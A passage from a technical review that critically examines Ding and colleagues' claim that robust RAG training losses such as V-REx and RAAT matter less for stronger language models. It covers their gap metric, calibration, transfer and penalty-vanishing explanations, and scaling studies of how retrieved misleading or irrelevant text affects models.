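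On Llama-3, the simple method averaged 47.01 with three random passages and 48.30 with one. V-REx scored only 0.15 points below the three-passage average. From the earlier model to Llama-3, V-REx's score relative to the simple method fell by 3.1 points when that method used three random passages on both models, and by 7.1 when it used one. More than half of the larger drop therefore depends on how many random passages the simple method uses.

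In this comparison, the WebQuestions scores for three-passage training don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. Llama-2's 45.18%, for instance, would be 125.6 out of 278. The single-passage scores do (42.45% is 118 questions). The three-passage scores may be averages over several runs, or Ding and colleagues may have used different test questions. Either would make the 2.96 less certain.

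The fairest comparison for V-REx would be standard fine-tuning on the same equally balanced data, which Ding and colleagues didn't run. RetRobust comes closest, since it also trains on passages of mixed quality. On HotpotQA, V-REx beat RetRobust by 3.1 points with Llama-2 and trailed it by 0.9 with Llama-3. Averaged over all four datasets, V-REx trailed by 2.3 points with Qwen1.5 and 0.7 with Qwen2.5. These results look much like those against random-passage training, so V-REx's lead with Llama-2 probably doesn't come only from seeing varied passages. However, RetRobust's mixture differs from V-REx's, and the number of prompts may differ too.

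Ding and colleagues also don't report how much their results vary between training runs. The 3.4-point lead on HotpotQA is hard to explain by which test questions happened to be chosen, because the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points. But this calculation treats the two trained models as fixed. Training again with a different random seed might produce a somewhat different model, and only repeated runs would show how different. Ding and colleagues also generated answers at each model's default temperature, which adds some randomness, most noticeably on a test set as small as WebQuestions.

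### A gap that can count harm as benefit

Ding and colleagues summarise their results with a different measure, the worst-to-best gap. They subtract the lowest score among the training strategies from the highest and divide by the lowest. For Qwen1.5 on HotpotQA, the lowest score is 24.44 and the highest is 29.68, so the gap is 21.44%. They treat a large gap as a sign that sophisticated training helps and a small one as a sign that it is no longer needed.

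The best strategy in the calculation can be a simple one. In the HotpotQA example, the best is standard fine-tuning on the top-ranked passage, and the worst is the RALM baseline. On TriviaQA, fine-tuning the same model on top-ranked passages is again best at 49.61, and V-REx is worst at 45.52, so the 8.99% gap measures the harm from choosing V-REx. V-REx is also the worst strategy counted for Llama-3 on Natural Questions, where the reported gap is 7.90%.

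The 7.90% also leaves out RALM, which did even worse. RALM does count in most of the other gaps, including those for HotpotQA above, and it has a large influence. For the four-set averages on the Qwen models, the effect of leaving it out is easy to work out:

| | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best strategy | RetRobust, 40.04 | RetRobust, 41.30 |
| Worst strategy | RALM, 36.23 | RALM, 38.36 |
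| Gap with RALM | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Worst strategy without RALM | V-REx, 37.73 | Irrelevant passages, 39.72 |
| Gap without RALM | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The gap shrinks between the two generations both with and without RALM, but a robust loss isn't the best strategy in any of these cases. Without RALM, the gap shrinks partly because V-REx is no longer the worst choice. On WebQuestions, however, the gap with RALM widened from 9.0% to 11.2%.

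Dividing by the worst score also makes the relative gap shrink as models improve, even if the difference in points stays the same. Three points are 10% of a score of 30 but 6% of a score of 50. This matters for the Llama pair because every trained Llama-3 model starts from a better base.

*On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, still relies on this measure. It gives a gap on WebQuestions of 59.60% for Llama-2 and 16.94% for Llama-3. The Llama-2 figure is among the most striking in the comparison but also among the least reliable, because it is based on only 278 questions and the lowest score is probably RALM's.

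The revision also adds a test on RAGuard, a benchmark of conflicting evidence made up of supporting, misleading and irrelevant passages from Reddit. Yang (2025) describes it as an answer to tests that use only clean passages or artificially inserted noise, which can make systems look more reliable than they are. All the systems tested did worse with misleading retrieved passages than with no retrieval.

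On RAGuard, Ding and colleagues found a gap between training strategies of 21.45% for Llama-2-7B and 1.92% for Llama-3-8B. This is their only test with passages that point to a wrong answer, so it matters for whether the fade extends beyond hard negatives and irrelevant text. The smaller gap suggests that the choice of strategy made little difference to Llama-3 there, but the model may not have resisted the misleading passages, since all the strategies might have failed about equally. We also can't tell from these gaps whether V-REx or RAAT was the best strategy for Llama-2, or therefore whether either loss had an advantage that disappeared in Llama-3. Neither version of the study reports a test on golden passages altered to state a wrong answer, like those of Fang and colleagues.

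### From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The claim that robust training matters less as models grow rests on a second experiment by Ding and colleagues, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They varied only the choice of training passages, using RetRobust's mixture or one top-ranked, golden or random passage, and tested only on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The experiment can therefore show whether the training data matters less in larger models, but not whether the V-REx and RAAT losses do, because they tried those losses only at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

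Comparing the Qwen2.5 models shows the effect of size most clearly, because they belong to the same generation. The table shows their exact match scores on Natural Questions. The 7B scores come from the main experiment.

| Parameters | RetRobust | Top-ranked | Golden | Random | Best minus worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 17.16 | 18.00 | 19.32 | 16.27 | 3.05 |
| 1.5B | 25.01 | 25.53 | 25.61 | 24.63 | 0.98 |
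| 3B | 29.46 | 29.86 | 30.08 | 29.34 | 0.74 |
| 7B | 34.60 | 34.72 | 33.77 | 34.08 | 0.95 |
| 32B | 35.67 | 35.90 | 35.29 | 36.09 | 0.80 |
| 72B | 39.99 | 39.87 | 38.86 | 39.95 | 1.13 |

The difference between the best and worst choice falls from 3.05 points to 0.98 as the model grows from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, then stays at about one point up to 72 billion. On HotpotQA, the smallest model scored between 17.69 (RetRobust) and 19.11 (golden), and the largest between 36.73 (golden) and 37.52 (top-ranked), so the difference fell from 1.42 points to 0.79. If the difference does shrink with size, it does so mostly in models smaller than those usually called powerful.

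As models grow, the ranking of the strategies changes more than the size of the differences between them. On Natural Questions, golden passages were best for the three smallest models and worst for the three largest. Random passages scored 3.05 points lower than golden ones in the 0.5B model and 1.09 points higher in the 72B model, and the difference shifted steadily across the four sizes in between. The smallest models may struggle to learn even from a clean passage, while larger ones can learn something from a mixture. On this reading, adding bad passages to the training data becomes more useful with size, at least over this range and in this family.

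The Llama models don't follow the same pattern. On Natural Questions, random passages beat golden ones by 2.02 points on Llama-3-8B but lost to them by 1.09 on Llama-3-70B. The gap between the best and worst of the four strategies doesn't shrink reliably with size either. On HotpotQA, it grew from 1.09 points on Llama-2-7B to 1.95 on Llama-2-70B, but narrowed from 1.20 on Llama-3-8B to 0.87 on Llama-3-70B. On Natural Questions, it was still 2.34 points on Llama-3-70B, twice the gap on the similarly large Qwen2.5-72B.

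Most of these differences are only two or three times the standard error of a single score, which is about half a point on either question set, and some are smaller. The figures may also contain copying errors. Llama-2-70B has identical exact match (40.39) and F1 (53.92) scores on Natural Questions for top-ranked and random passages, which would be quite a coincidence for two separately trained models.

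The sweep also shows that size is a poor measure of strength. Mistral-7B scored 44.35 on Natural Questions after training on top-ranked passages, well above the best score for Qwen2.5-72B (39.99), a newer model with ten times as many parameters. The choice of training passages still changed Mistral-7B's score by 2.83 points, nearly as much as it changed the 0.5B Qwen model's, so a model that does well on the task can still be sensitive to what it trains on.

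### Later tests with different baselines

RAAT ranks differently in a more recent comparison. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how passage order affects the answer, but they also tested RetRobust, RAAT and ATM on Llama-3-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B. They gave each model five passages and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference. The table averages their results over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, each with two retrievers.

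| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.66 | 48.08 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 42.13 | 41.18 |
| RetRobust | 47.08 | 47.47 |
| RAAT | 47.50 | 47.94 |
| ATM | 48.82 | 49.24 |

RAAT beats standard fine-tuning by 5.4 points on Llama-3 and 6.8 on Qwen3, but Ding and colleagues found it 4 points behind random-passage training on the same Llama-3 model. The two leads over standard fine-tuning are therefore not enough to conclude that adversarial training is becoming more valuable.

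RAAT's large lead over standard fine-tuning may be mostly because it avoided whatever made standard fine-tuning do unusually badly here. Standard fine-tuning left both models worse than they were without any training. Most of the drop was on TriviaQA, where Qwen3's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 51.9% with one retriever and from 69.6% to 54.5% with the other. The accuracy measure favours longer answers, which are more likely to contain the reference answer, but F1 fell by even more, so answer length doesn't explain the loss.

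Compared with no training, the benefit does shrink. RAAT raised Llama-3's score by 1.8 points but lowered Qwen3's by 0.1. RetRobust went from a gain of 1.4 to a loss of 0.6, and ATM's gain fell from 3.2 to 1.2. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' general conclusion that a capable model has less to gain from robust training, although Llama-3 and Qwen3 differ in model family as well as generation.

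RetRobust is again the most useful comparison for judging what the losses add, because it trains on noisy passages with the ordinary loss. RAAT beat it by 0.4 points on Llama-3 and 0.5 on Qwen3, and ATM beat it by 1.7 and 1.8. These leads are small and practically the same on both models. RAAT and ATM also train on different passages from RetRobust, so their losses may not be the reason for the leads. Still, the leads would probably narrow if the adversarial losses were losing their value relative to simpler robust training, and they don't. Zhang and colleagues didn't test V-REx, so their results can't confirm or refute the decline in benefit that Ding and colleagues found for it.

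The ranking may also depend on which bad passages appear in the test. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the least relevant passages in the training prompts with random ones. The trained models coped better with the same kind of noise in the test, but not necessarily with other changes, such as receiving 20 passages without re-ranking. Llama-3.2-1B without fine-tuning seemed to handle changes in the relevant passages better than any of its fine-tuned versions. Ding and colleagues' test used one retriever and five top-ranked passages, so it could miss a benefit that exists under other conditions, or find one that doesn't carry over.

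Exact match can also hide a failure that robust training doesn't fix in either older or newer models. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the untrained model could answer from memory and whether any of three retrieved passages contained the answer. For Llama-2-7B, neither source held the answer to 1,241 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. For the newer Llama-3-8B, the number was 1,159, so the share fell only from 34% to 32%. On WebQuestions, it fell from 43% to 42%.

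Sun and colleagues tested RAAT- and RetRobust-trained models on 3,000 questions sampled from three datasets. The models never abstained, even though they were prompted to admit when they didn't know. Both methods had trained them to answer every time. Two training methods with equal exact match could therefore differ greatly in how many false answers they give users.

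## Why might the benefit shrink?

Ding and colleagues suggest that stronger models don't need elaborate robust training because they are already less confident when they are wrong, generalise from simple training to new questions, and attend to the right passage. Research outside retrieval suggests that the penalty may stop having any effect once a large network fits its training data, or may start to reduce accuracy once the model has little left to gain. Any of these accounts can explain a fading benefit only if it is true of strong models and less true of Llama-2, the only model on which V-REx had a clear lead.

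### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Ding and colleagues measure confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer. They then subtract its average confidence in wrong answers from its average confidence in right ones. On HotpotQA, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | Untrained | Random-passage training | V-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | −2.0 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
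| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 |

Untrained Llama-2 was more confident when it was wrong, while untrained Llama-3 was more confident when it was right. Ding and colleagues conclude that newer models already have this ability, so special training adds less. But compared with random-passage training, V-REx widened the confidence gap between right and wrong answers by 2.3 points on Llama-3 and 0.5 on Llama-2. It had this larger effect on Llama-3 even though its lead in accuracy had disappeared there.

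The other question sets don't support the explanation either. On Natural Questions, V-REx's extra effect also grew between the two Llama models, from 0.2 to 1.6 points. It fell on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and on the Qwen pair it fell on all four sets. However, the newer Qwen model wasn't better at separating right from wrong before training, since its untrained gap was smaller than the older model's on every set.

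A wider gap doesn't seem to go with better answers either. On Qwen1.5, V-REx produced a wider gap than random-passage training on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but scored lower on all three. On WebQuestions, it produced a narrower gap and scored higher. Exact match gives no credit for doubting a wrong answer, so doubt can help only if the model acts on it, for instance by abstaining or choosing a different answer.

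The −2.0 for untrained Llama-2 may also be a poor measure of whether the model could detect its own errors, because many of its "wrong" answers were probably right answers in the wrong format.

Ding and colleagues call this gap calibration, but a model is usually called calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A model that reported 36% confidence on every question and was right 36% of the time would be perfectly calibrated overall, with a gap of zero. After random-passage training, Llama-3's confidence on HotpotQA averaged about 88%, while its exact-match score was 36%. Exact match misses some correct answers, but hardly enough to explain the 52-point difference.

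Averaging over tokens also inflates confidence. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.4 and the next two 0.99 each, because the rest of the name follows from its beginning. The average is 0.79, but the probability of the whole name is 0.39. The gap can show that a model's confidence carries some information about correctness, but not that the confidence is accurate.

### Transfer to other question sets

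Ding and colleagues also trained each model on HotpotQA alone and tested it on the other three datasets. The table shows V-REx's lead in exact match over random-passage training. The HotpotQA column gives the result on the dataset used for training.

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | +3.44 | −0.29 | +0.71 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.79 | +0.16 | +2.24 | −0.26 |
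| Qwen1.5-7B | −1.88 | +0.10 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.67 | +0.04 | −2.88 | −0.12 |

On the two large transfer sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the methods score within a point of each other on every model. The gaps are wider on WebQuestions, but the widest amounts to only eight questions. Simple training therefore transfers about as well as V-REx. This is as true of Llama-2 as of the newer models, so it can't explain why a benefit would shrink in stronger models.

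Another problem in the Llama-2 row is that V-REx's 3.4-point lead appeared only on the dataset used for training, even though researchers developed invariance objectives to improve performance on data unlike the training data. But Ding and colleagues' training environments differed in the quality of the retrieved passages, not in the kind of question, so the model could not learn from them which patterns fail on trivia questions. A fairer test of V-REx would keep the questions similar and change the retriever.

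"Transfers well" here means that the methods score about the same as each other, though the models can still lose accuracy. Random-passage training on HotpotQA instead of Natural Questions lowered exact match on Natural Questions by 7.1 points for Llama-2 and 9.2 for Llama-3. On WebQuestions, Llama-3 scored 28.7 after training on HotpotQA, compared with 27.0 untrained and 53.2 after training on WebQuestions itself. TriviaQA was the exception, as both Llama models did better on it after training on HotpotQA than after training on TriviaQA, Llama-2 by 7.7 points. In these comparisons, Llama-3, the stronger model, doesn't seem to generalise better than Llama-2.

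Theory gives some reason to expect simple training on varied passages to do well. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that read clinical notes and pick up on the writing style of the doctor or nurse instead of the patient's condition. They generate a version of each note in every caregiver's style, keep the label fixed, and minimise the ordinary average loss, so that style no longer predicts the label. They show that this can require less data than reweighting the existing notes, provided the rewritten notes are realistic. When they trained on one hospital's notes to detect clinical conditions and tested on notes from elsewhere, IRM, GroupDRO and reweighting all helped, but rewriting helped more, raising precision by over 7 points and recall by over 8 compared with standard training.

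Pairing a question with varied passages while keeping the answer fixed is similar to rewriting a clinical note in different styles. The closest match is Fang and colleagues' control model, which was trained on four versions of each question with the ordinary loss and performed almost as well as RAAT. But changing a passage can remove the evidence for the answer, whereas a rewritten clinical note should still describe the same patient.

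Variety also doesn't explain much of the transfer result. After training on HotpotQA with only irrelevant passages, Llama-2 scored 31.10 on Natural Questions, almost the same as after random-passage training (31.08). Training on golden passages gave 30.59. So most of what transferred was probably the habit of giving short answers. If so, the test has little power to distinguish between the training methods.

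### Attention and speed of learning

To see how simple training works, Ding and colleagues plotted each layer's attention to each passage for one question. After training with V-REx, random passages or top-ranked passages, attention in layers 9 to 16 was concentrated on the passage containing the answer. The untrained model's attention was not focused on that passage in the same way, and its answer was wrong.

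One case can show that simple training can produce this pattern, but not how often it does so or whether V-REx would produce it more often on harder questions. The passage with the answer was also labelled as the first document, so a similar pattern would appear whether the model had learned to recognise the answer or merely to favour the first passage.

Even consistent attention to the golden passage wouldn't prove that the model used it. One could test this by blocking attention to that passage and checking whether the answer changes, over thousands of questions and with the passage in different positions. Attention would explain the fading benefit only if Llama-2 needed V-REx to find the golden passage while Llama-3 found it after simple training, and a single plot can't establish that difference.

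The training curves have a similar limitation. Training on random passages reached its best F1 score in fewer steps than training on golden passages, and that score was 2 to 3 points higher. Ding and colleagues see this as a reason why powerful models don't need careful passage selection. But the pattern held for both Llama-2 and Llama-3, and the curves don't include V-REx. They are evidence for using random passages instead of golden ones at any model strength tested, but they don't show whether the benefit of the V-REx loss shrinks in stronger models.

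### A penalty that goes silent

V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments. A network large enough to fit every training example can bring all the risks close to zero, which leaves little difference to penalise. If every risk lies between 0 and ε, their variance is at most ε²/4.

The earlier example had risks of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 with golden, top-ranked and noisy passages. If training makes each risk a hundred times smaller, their sum falls from 3 to 0.03, but their variance falls ten-thousandfold, from 0.38 to 0.000038. At β = 3, the weights on the three environments change from −0.4, 0.8 and 2.6 to 0.986, 0.998 and 1.016, so V-REx becomes almost identical to standard fine-tuning with equally weighted environments. This happens whether the model reached its low risks by using the passages well or by memorising the training answers.

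IRMv1 has the same weakness. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the risks add up to at most δ, the squared slope that IRMv1 penalises is at most 2Lδ in every environment, where L limits how fast the slope can change as the dummy multiplier w moves. This is because a loss can't go below zero, so a smooth loss near zero can't be falling steeply. A network that reaches a low training loss through a shortcut therefore automatically has a small IRMv1 penalty.

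Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a stronger result for linear classifiers with far more dimensions than training examples. Their data contain a genuine signal, the same in both environments, and a spurious one whose strength varies. They showed that there are cases with all of these properties:

- A classifier that fits every training example and ignores the spurious signal exists.
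- No learning method can reliably find it from the data. With at least 99% probability, any classifier that a method learns and that separates the training examples by more than a chosen margin, however small, does no better than guessing when the spurious signal changes in the worst way.
- A method that doesn't insist on fitting every example can still find an accurate and nearly invariant classifier.

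With so many dimensions, the learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples. To fit them all, it must put weight on the examples from the environment where the spurious signal is strong. Those examples share that signal, so it adds up and can outweigh the weaker genuine signal.

In simulations, Wald and colleagues trained models with V-REx, IRMv1 and GroupDRO on 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another. All three methods produced more robust models than standard training when the data had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the models began to fit the training data perfectly and this advantage faded, until IRMv1 was practically the same as standard training.

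The V-REx penalty still worked as part of a two-step method. The first step used half of the data to fit a separate classifier to each environment, and the second used the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers. The penalty applied only in the second step, where there were just two numbers to adjust and the classifiers had not been fitted to the examples. This version stayed robust as the number of dimensions grew. The problem was therefore applying the penalty to data that the model could fit perfectly, rather than the penalty alone.

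Successful text experiments with IRM avoided this problem by design. For two-way classification, Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear layer with one weight for each of the frozen encoder's 768 outputs, using at least 70,000 examples. In their planted-word tests, they also flipped a fifth of the labels at random. A layer this small can't memorise that many random errors, so the risks stay above zero and the penalty keeps working.

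A penalty that is near zero at the end of training may still have had an effect earlier, though. On the coloured digits, Yoshida and Slavakis found that IRMv1's penalty approached zero over the last 50 epochs. IRMv1 still scored 64.7%, compared with 30.9% for standard training, so the penalty had presumably steered the network earlier in training. Both of their modified versions scored higher than IRMv1, with the better one reaching 68.1%. On PACS, a set of photographs, drawings and other images, neither IRMv1 nor the modified versions beat standard training, which scored 76.7%.

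Nobody has shown that V-REx lost its lead in retrieval because its penalty vanished as training risks approached zero, and there are reasons to doubt it. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are nearly the same size, and even the smaller has roughly 75,000 parameters for every HotpotQA training question. Both have ample capacity to memorise the data, so size alone wouldn't make the penalty vanish in only one of them. Ding and colleagues also trained for at most three epochs at a learning rate of one millionth, low enough that the training risks may never have come close to zero. And a vanished penalty should make V-REx tie with standard fine-tuning on the same data, which wouldn't by itself explain why V-REx scored more than three points below random-passage training with Qwen1.5 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

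To test whether the benefit shrinks because the penalty vanishes during training, researchers would need to record each environment's risk throughout training and the size of the penalty's gradient relative to that of the ordinary loss. They would also need to measure the risks on new questions under the same retrieval conditions. If this explanation is right, the training risks should approach zero in every environment while the risks on new questions remain unequal, and this should happen sooner or more completely in Llama-3 than in Llama-2. Computing the penalty on held-out questions, as Wald and colleagues did in their second step, should then restore some of V-REx's lead.

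WebQuestions would be a good place to look for overfitting first, because its 2,474 training questions are the easiest to memorise. On this dataset, V-REx made all four models more confident in both their right and wrong answers than random-passage training did. Qwen2.5's confidence in its wrong answers, for example, was 84.2% with random-passage training and 91.7% with V-REx. Overfitting could cause this, but so could other differences in the training.

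### When the penalty costs more than it gains

Finally, the penalty may keep working but do more harm than good. *DivIL* (2025) uses the term "over-invariance" for cases where a crude penalty suppresses useful, stable features along with the spurious ones. In retrieval, one such feature might be that a passage directly states the answer. If the penalty makes a model rely less on this feature, accuracy with golden passages will fall.

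Whether the IRM penalty helps overall depends on how often the model would otherwise be misled. In the film-review experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues, the strong penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 4.3 points but raised it from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading actor's name. For a mixture of just these two kinds, the penalty raises overall accuracy only if more than 31% of the reviews are misleading. If a stronger model gained half as much on misleading reviews and lost the same amount on unaltered ones, the threshold would rise to 47%, so the penalty could lower its accuracy on data where it helps a weaker model.

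Unlike the others, this account explains why V-REx fell behind simple training on three of the four models instead of matching it. The confidence data weakly support it. In seven of eight comparisons on the Qwen models, V-REx's accuracy relative to random-passage training moved in the same direction as its confidence in correct answers. On TriviaQA with Qwen1.5, for instance, that confidence fell from 95.2% to 89.9% and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Pressure to accept a higher loss on easy prompts could cause both drops.

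The results for the two Qwen generations fit this explanation less well. If V-REx starts to hurt performance once a model has little left to gain, its deficit should be larger on the newer model, but it was larger on the older one. The older model might already have had little to gain, or the same β might have imposed a stronger penalty on it.

Separate scores for prompts with and without a golden passage would test this account. If it is correct, V-REx should lose accuracy mainly on prompts with a golden passage, and should lose less as β falls towards zero. If V-REx trails by as much at β = 0, the cause must be the training data or its weighting, not the penalty.

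## Are larger models misled less by what they retrieve?

If better models need robust losses less, larger models should be harder to mislead even before fine-tuning on retrieved passages. Researchers have tested many models without this fine-tuning (called "untrained" in this section), and whether size helps depends on the kind of misleading text.

### Adding a bad passage to a golden one

Fang and colleagues also ran six untrained models on their RAAT test, in which every prompt contains a golden passage. The table shows exact match with the golden passage alone, then the points lost when each kind of bad passage was added.

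| Model | Golden only | Irrelevant | Hard negative | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.8 | −8.9 | −12.1 | −13.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.0 | −5.5 | −7.0 | −7.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 56.6 | −1.4 | −5.2 | −8.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 47.1 | −1.0 | −6.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 51.4 | −0.2 | −5.3 | −10.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 60.5 | −0.2 | −3.6 | −5.9 |

Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-2's losses fell by about two fifths for every kind of bad passage. Between 13 and 70 billion, the loss from irrelevant passages fell by another three quarters and the loss from hard negatives by a quarter, but the loss from counterfactual passages didn't fall (it rose by half a point, which is within the sampling error). The two Qwen models also lost about ten points each to counterfactual passages, although one is twice the size of the other.

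It is a little surprising that counterfactual passages remained so harmful, because a larger model probably knows more of the answers and the golden passage was there to contradict the false one.

Model family and training mattered about as much as size. Qwen-7B lost less to irrelevant passages than Llama-2-70B did. Without fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B lost an average of 11.5 points across the three kinds of bad passage, while Llama-2-70B lost 5.0. Fine-tuning the 7B model on golden passages alone reduced its average loss to 5.9 points, almost as low as the 70B model's.

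### The pull of words already in the prompt

Some of these errors may occur because language models tend to raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues called this effect "contextual entrainment" in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). They traced it to 3–10% of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Switching those heads off greatly weakened the effect.

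Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with model size. They had models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without a short context in front. The measure uses logits, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For a token t, entrainment is

Δₜ = logit(t | context) − logit(t | no context)

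An increase of 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7 against any token whose logit stays the same. Kukreja and colleagues computed Δ for the right answer, here "Berlin", and for a distractor, which is a wrong token that appears in the context. The distractor's Δ is the pull of the context towards a wrong answer. They then fitted a power law to the pull E at different parameter counts N:

E(N) = a · Nᵇ

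A negative exponent b means the pull weakens as models grow. At b = −0.33, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the pull to slightly less than half, and at b = +0.22 it raises the pull to about 1.7 times its original strength.

The table shows their results for Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The last column is the logit of the right answer minus that of the distractor when the context is present, so a negative number means the model gives the distractor the higher logit.

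| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Pull, 111M → 13B | Exponent b | Right answer's lead, 111M → 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 → 2.30 | −0.33 | −5.5 → 1.0 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 → 3.90 | −0.14 | −4.1 → 4.4 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 → 4.61 | +0.09 | 3.3 → 6.0 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.82 → 1.97 | +0.22 | 5.5 → 8.2 |

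The pull of a false statement fell to a quarter of its original strength, while the pull of a random word more than doubled. Both changed in the same directions in Pythia, a second model family. Between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, the pull of a false statement fell from 4.85 to 2.06, and that of a random word rose from 1.68 to 2.78. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. They suggest that larger models get better both at repeating patterns from the context and at rejecting text that conflicts with their knowledge. The second ability helps only when the text makes a relevant claim.

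The last column complicates the second half of that conclusion. A random word gained more from being in the prompt, but the right answer's lead over it still grew from 5.5 to 8.2, because larger models scored the right answer much higher to begin with. So a random word was less likely to outscore the right answer in the larger model, which is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages reduce larger models' accuracy less. With a counterfactual context, only the 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer the higher score on average, and by a small margin.

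Cerebras-GPT's counterfactual pull levelled off in the larger models, which the power law doesn't capture. It fell only from 2.46 at 2.7 billion parameters to 2.30 at 13 billion, whereas the fitted exponent implies a drop of about 40%. Pythia's pull kept falling, from 2.93 at 2.8 billion parameters to 2.06 at 12 billion. Both families date from 2023, and neither was trained to follow instructions. A one-sentence context is also much simpler than a prompt with several retrieved passages.

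In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) extended the measurement to whole sentences and to 20 models from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much the average log-probability per token of a sentence, as a reply, increased when that sentence had appeared in the prompt. For statements of opinion, the increase shrank with model size, from 3.91 in Qwen3-0.6B to 3.35 in Qwen3-32B. It also shrank with size for true statements about a different subject from the question.

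For counterfactual sentences, however, the increase grew slightly with size, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found. The two measures differ, so both results may be right. A larger model may assign a false sentence a lower probability to begin with, which leaves more room for that probability to rise when the sentence appears in the prompt. A bigger rise doesn't necessarily mean the model gives the false answer more often.

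Liu and Chu also compared the accuracy of base models with that of instruction-tuned versions of the same size. The table shows accuracy without context and with a counterfactual sentence in the prompt.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 → 22.4 | 79.2 → 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0 → 29.3 | 80.8 → 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 → 38.1 | 80.8 → 64.6 |

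Instruction tuning removed roughly half of the loss without a change in model size. Scaling trends in base models may therefore be weak evidence about the chat models that people use for retrieval.

### Known answers that retrieval displaces

The experiments so far used bad passages that researchers had chosen or written. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used whatever two ordinary retrievers returned from Wikipedia. They gave 11 open and commercial models between 5 and 100 passages for each of 1,500 questions, and scored the models on three measures:

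- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieved passages is at least as good as the answer without them.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as with any smaller number of passages.
- Retrieval order robustness is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the score when the same passages appear in the original, reversed or shuffled order.

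All the models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90%. Accuracy generally rose with size, but robustness showed no consistent trend. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model was more robust overall than the 70-billion-parameter one, mainly because it had a higher no-degradation rate.

Cao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model answering more questions correctly without retrieval, which leaves more correct answers for retrieval to displace. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly without retrieval, and retrieval makes it get a share l of those wrong, its no-degradation rate is 1 − p·l. A larger model has a higher p, so its rate can be lower even when its l is also lower.

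*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) shows this happening. Pandey first asked Qwen2.5 models each question without passages and labelled those they got right as known. He then repeated the known questions with ordinary retrieved passages, most of which lacked the answer, and with a golden passage. The last column of the table applies the formula above to his figures for ordinary retrieval.

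| Parameters | Questions known | Known answers lost, ordinary retrieval | Known answers lost, golden passage | Implied no-degradation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 9.0% | 64.0% | 57.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B | 13.6% | 53.6% | 45.6% | 92.7% |
| 7B | 18.5% | 51.2% | 41.6% | 90.5% |

The larger models lost more answers in total but a smaller share of what they knew. The share lost is the better measure of how easily a model is misled, and by that measure larger models are misled less. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also reports that distracting text causes smaller losses in larger Qwen3 models, though the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters barely differ.

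Overall accuracy matters more to someone deploying a model. Ordinary retrieval lowered it for all of Pandey's models, by 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters, because they lost more correct answers than they gained. Cao and colleagues calculate that Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, would gain about 12 points if retrieval never made its answers worse.

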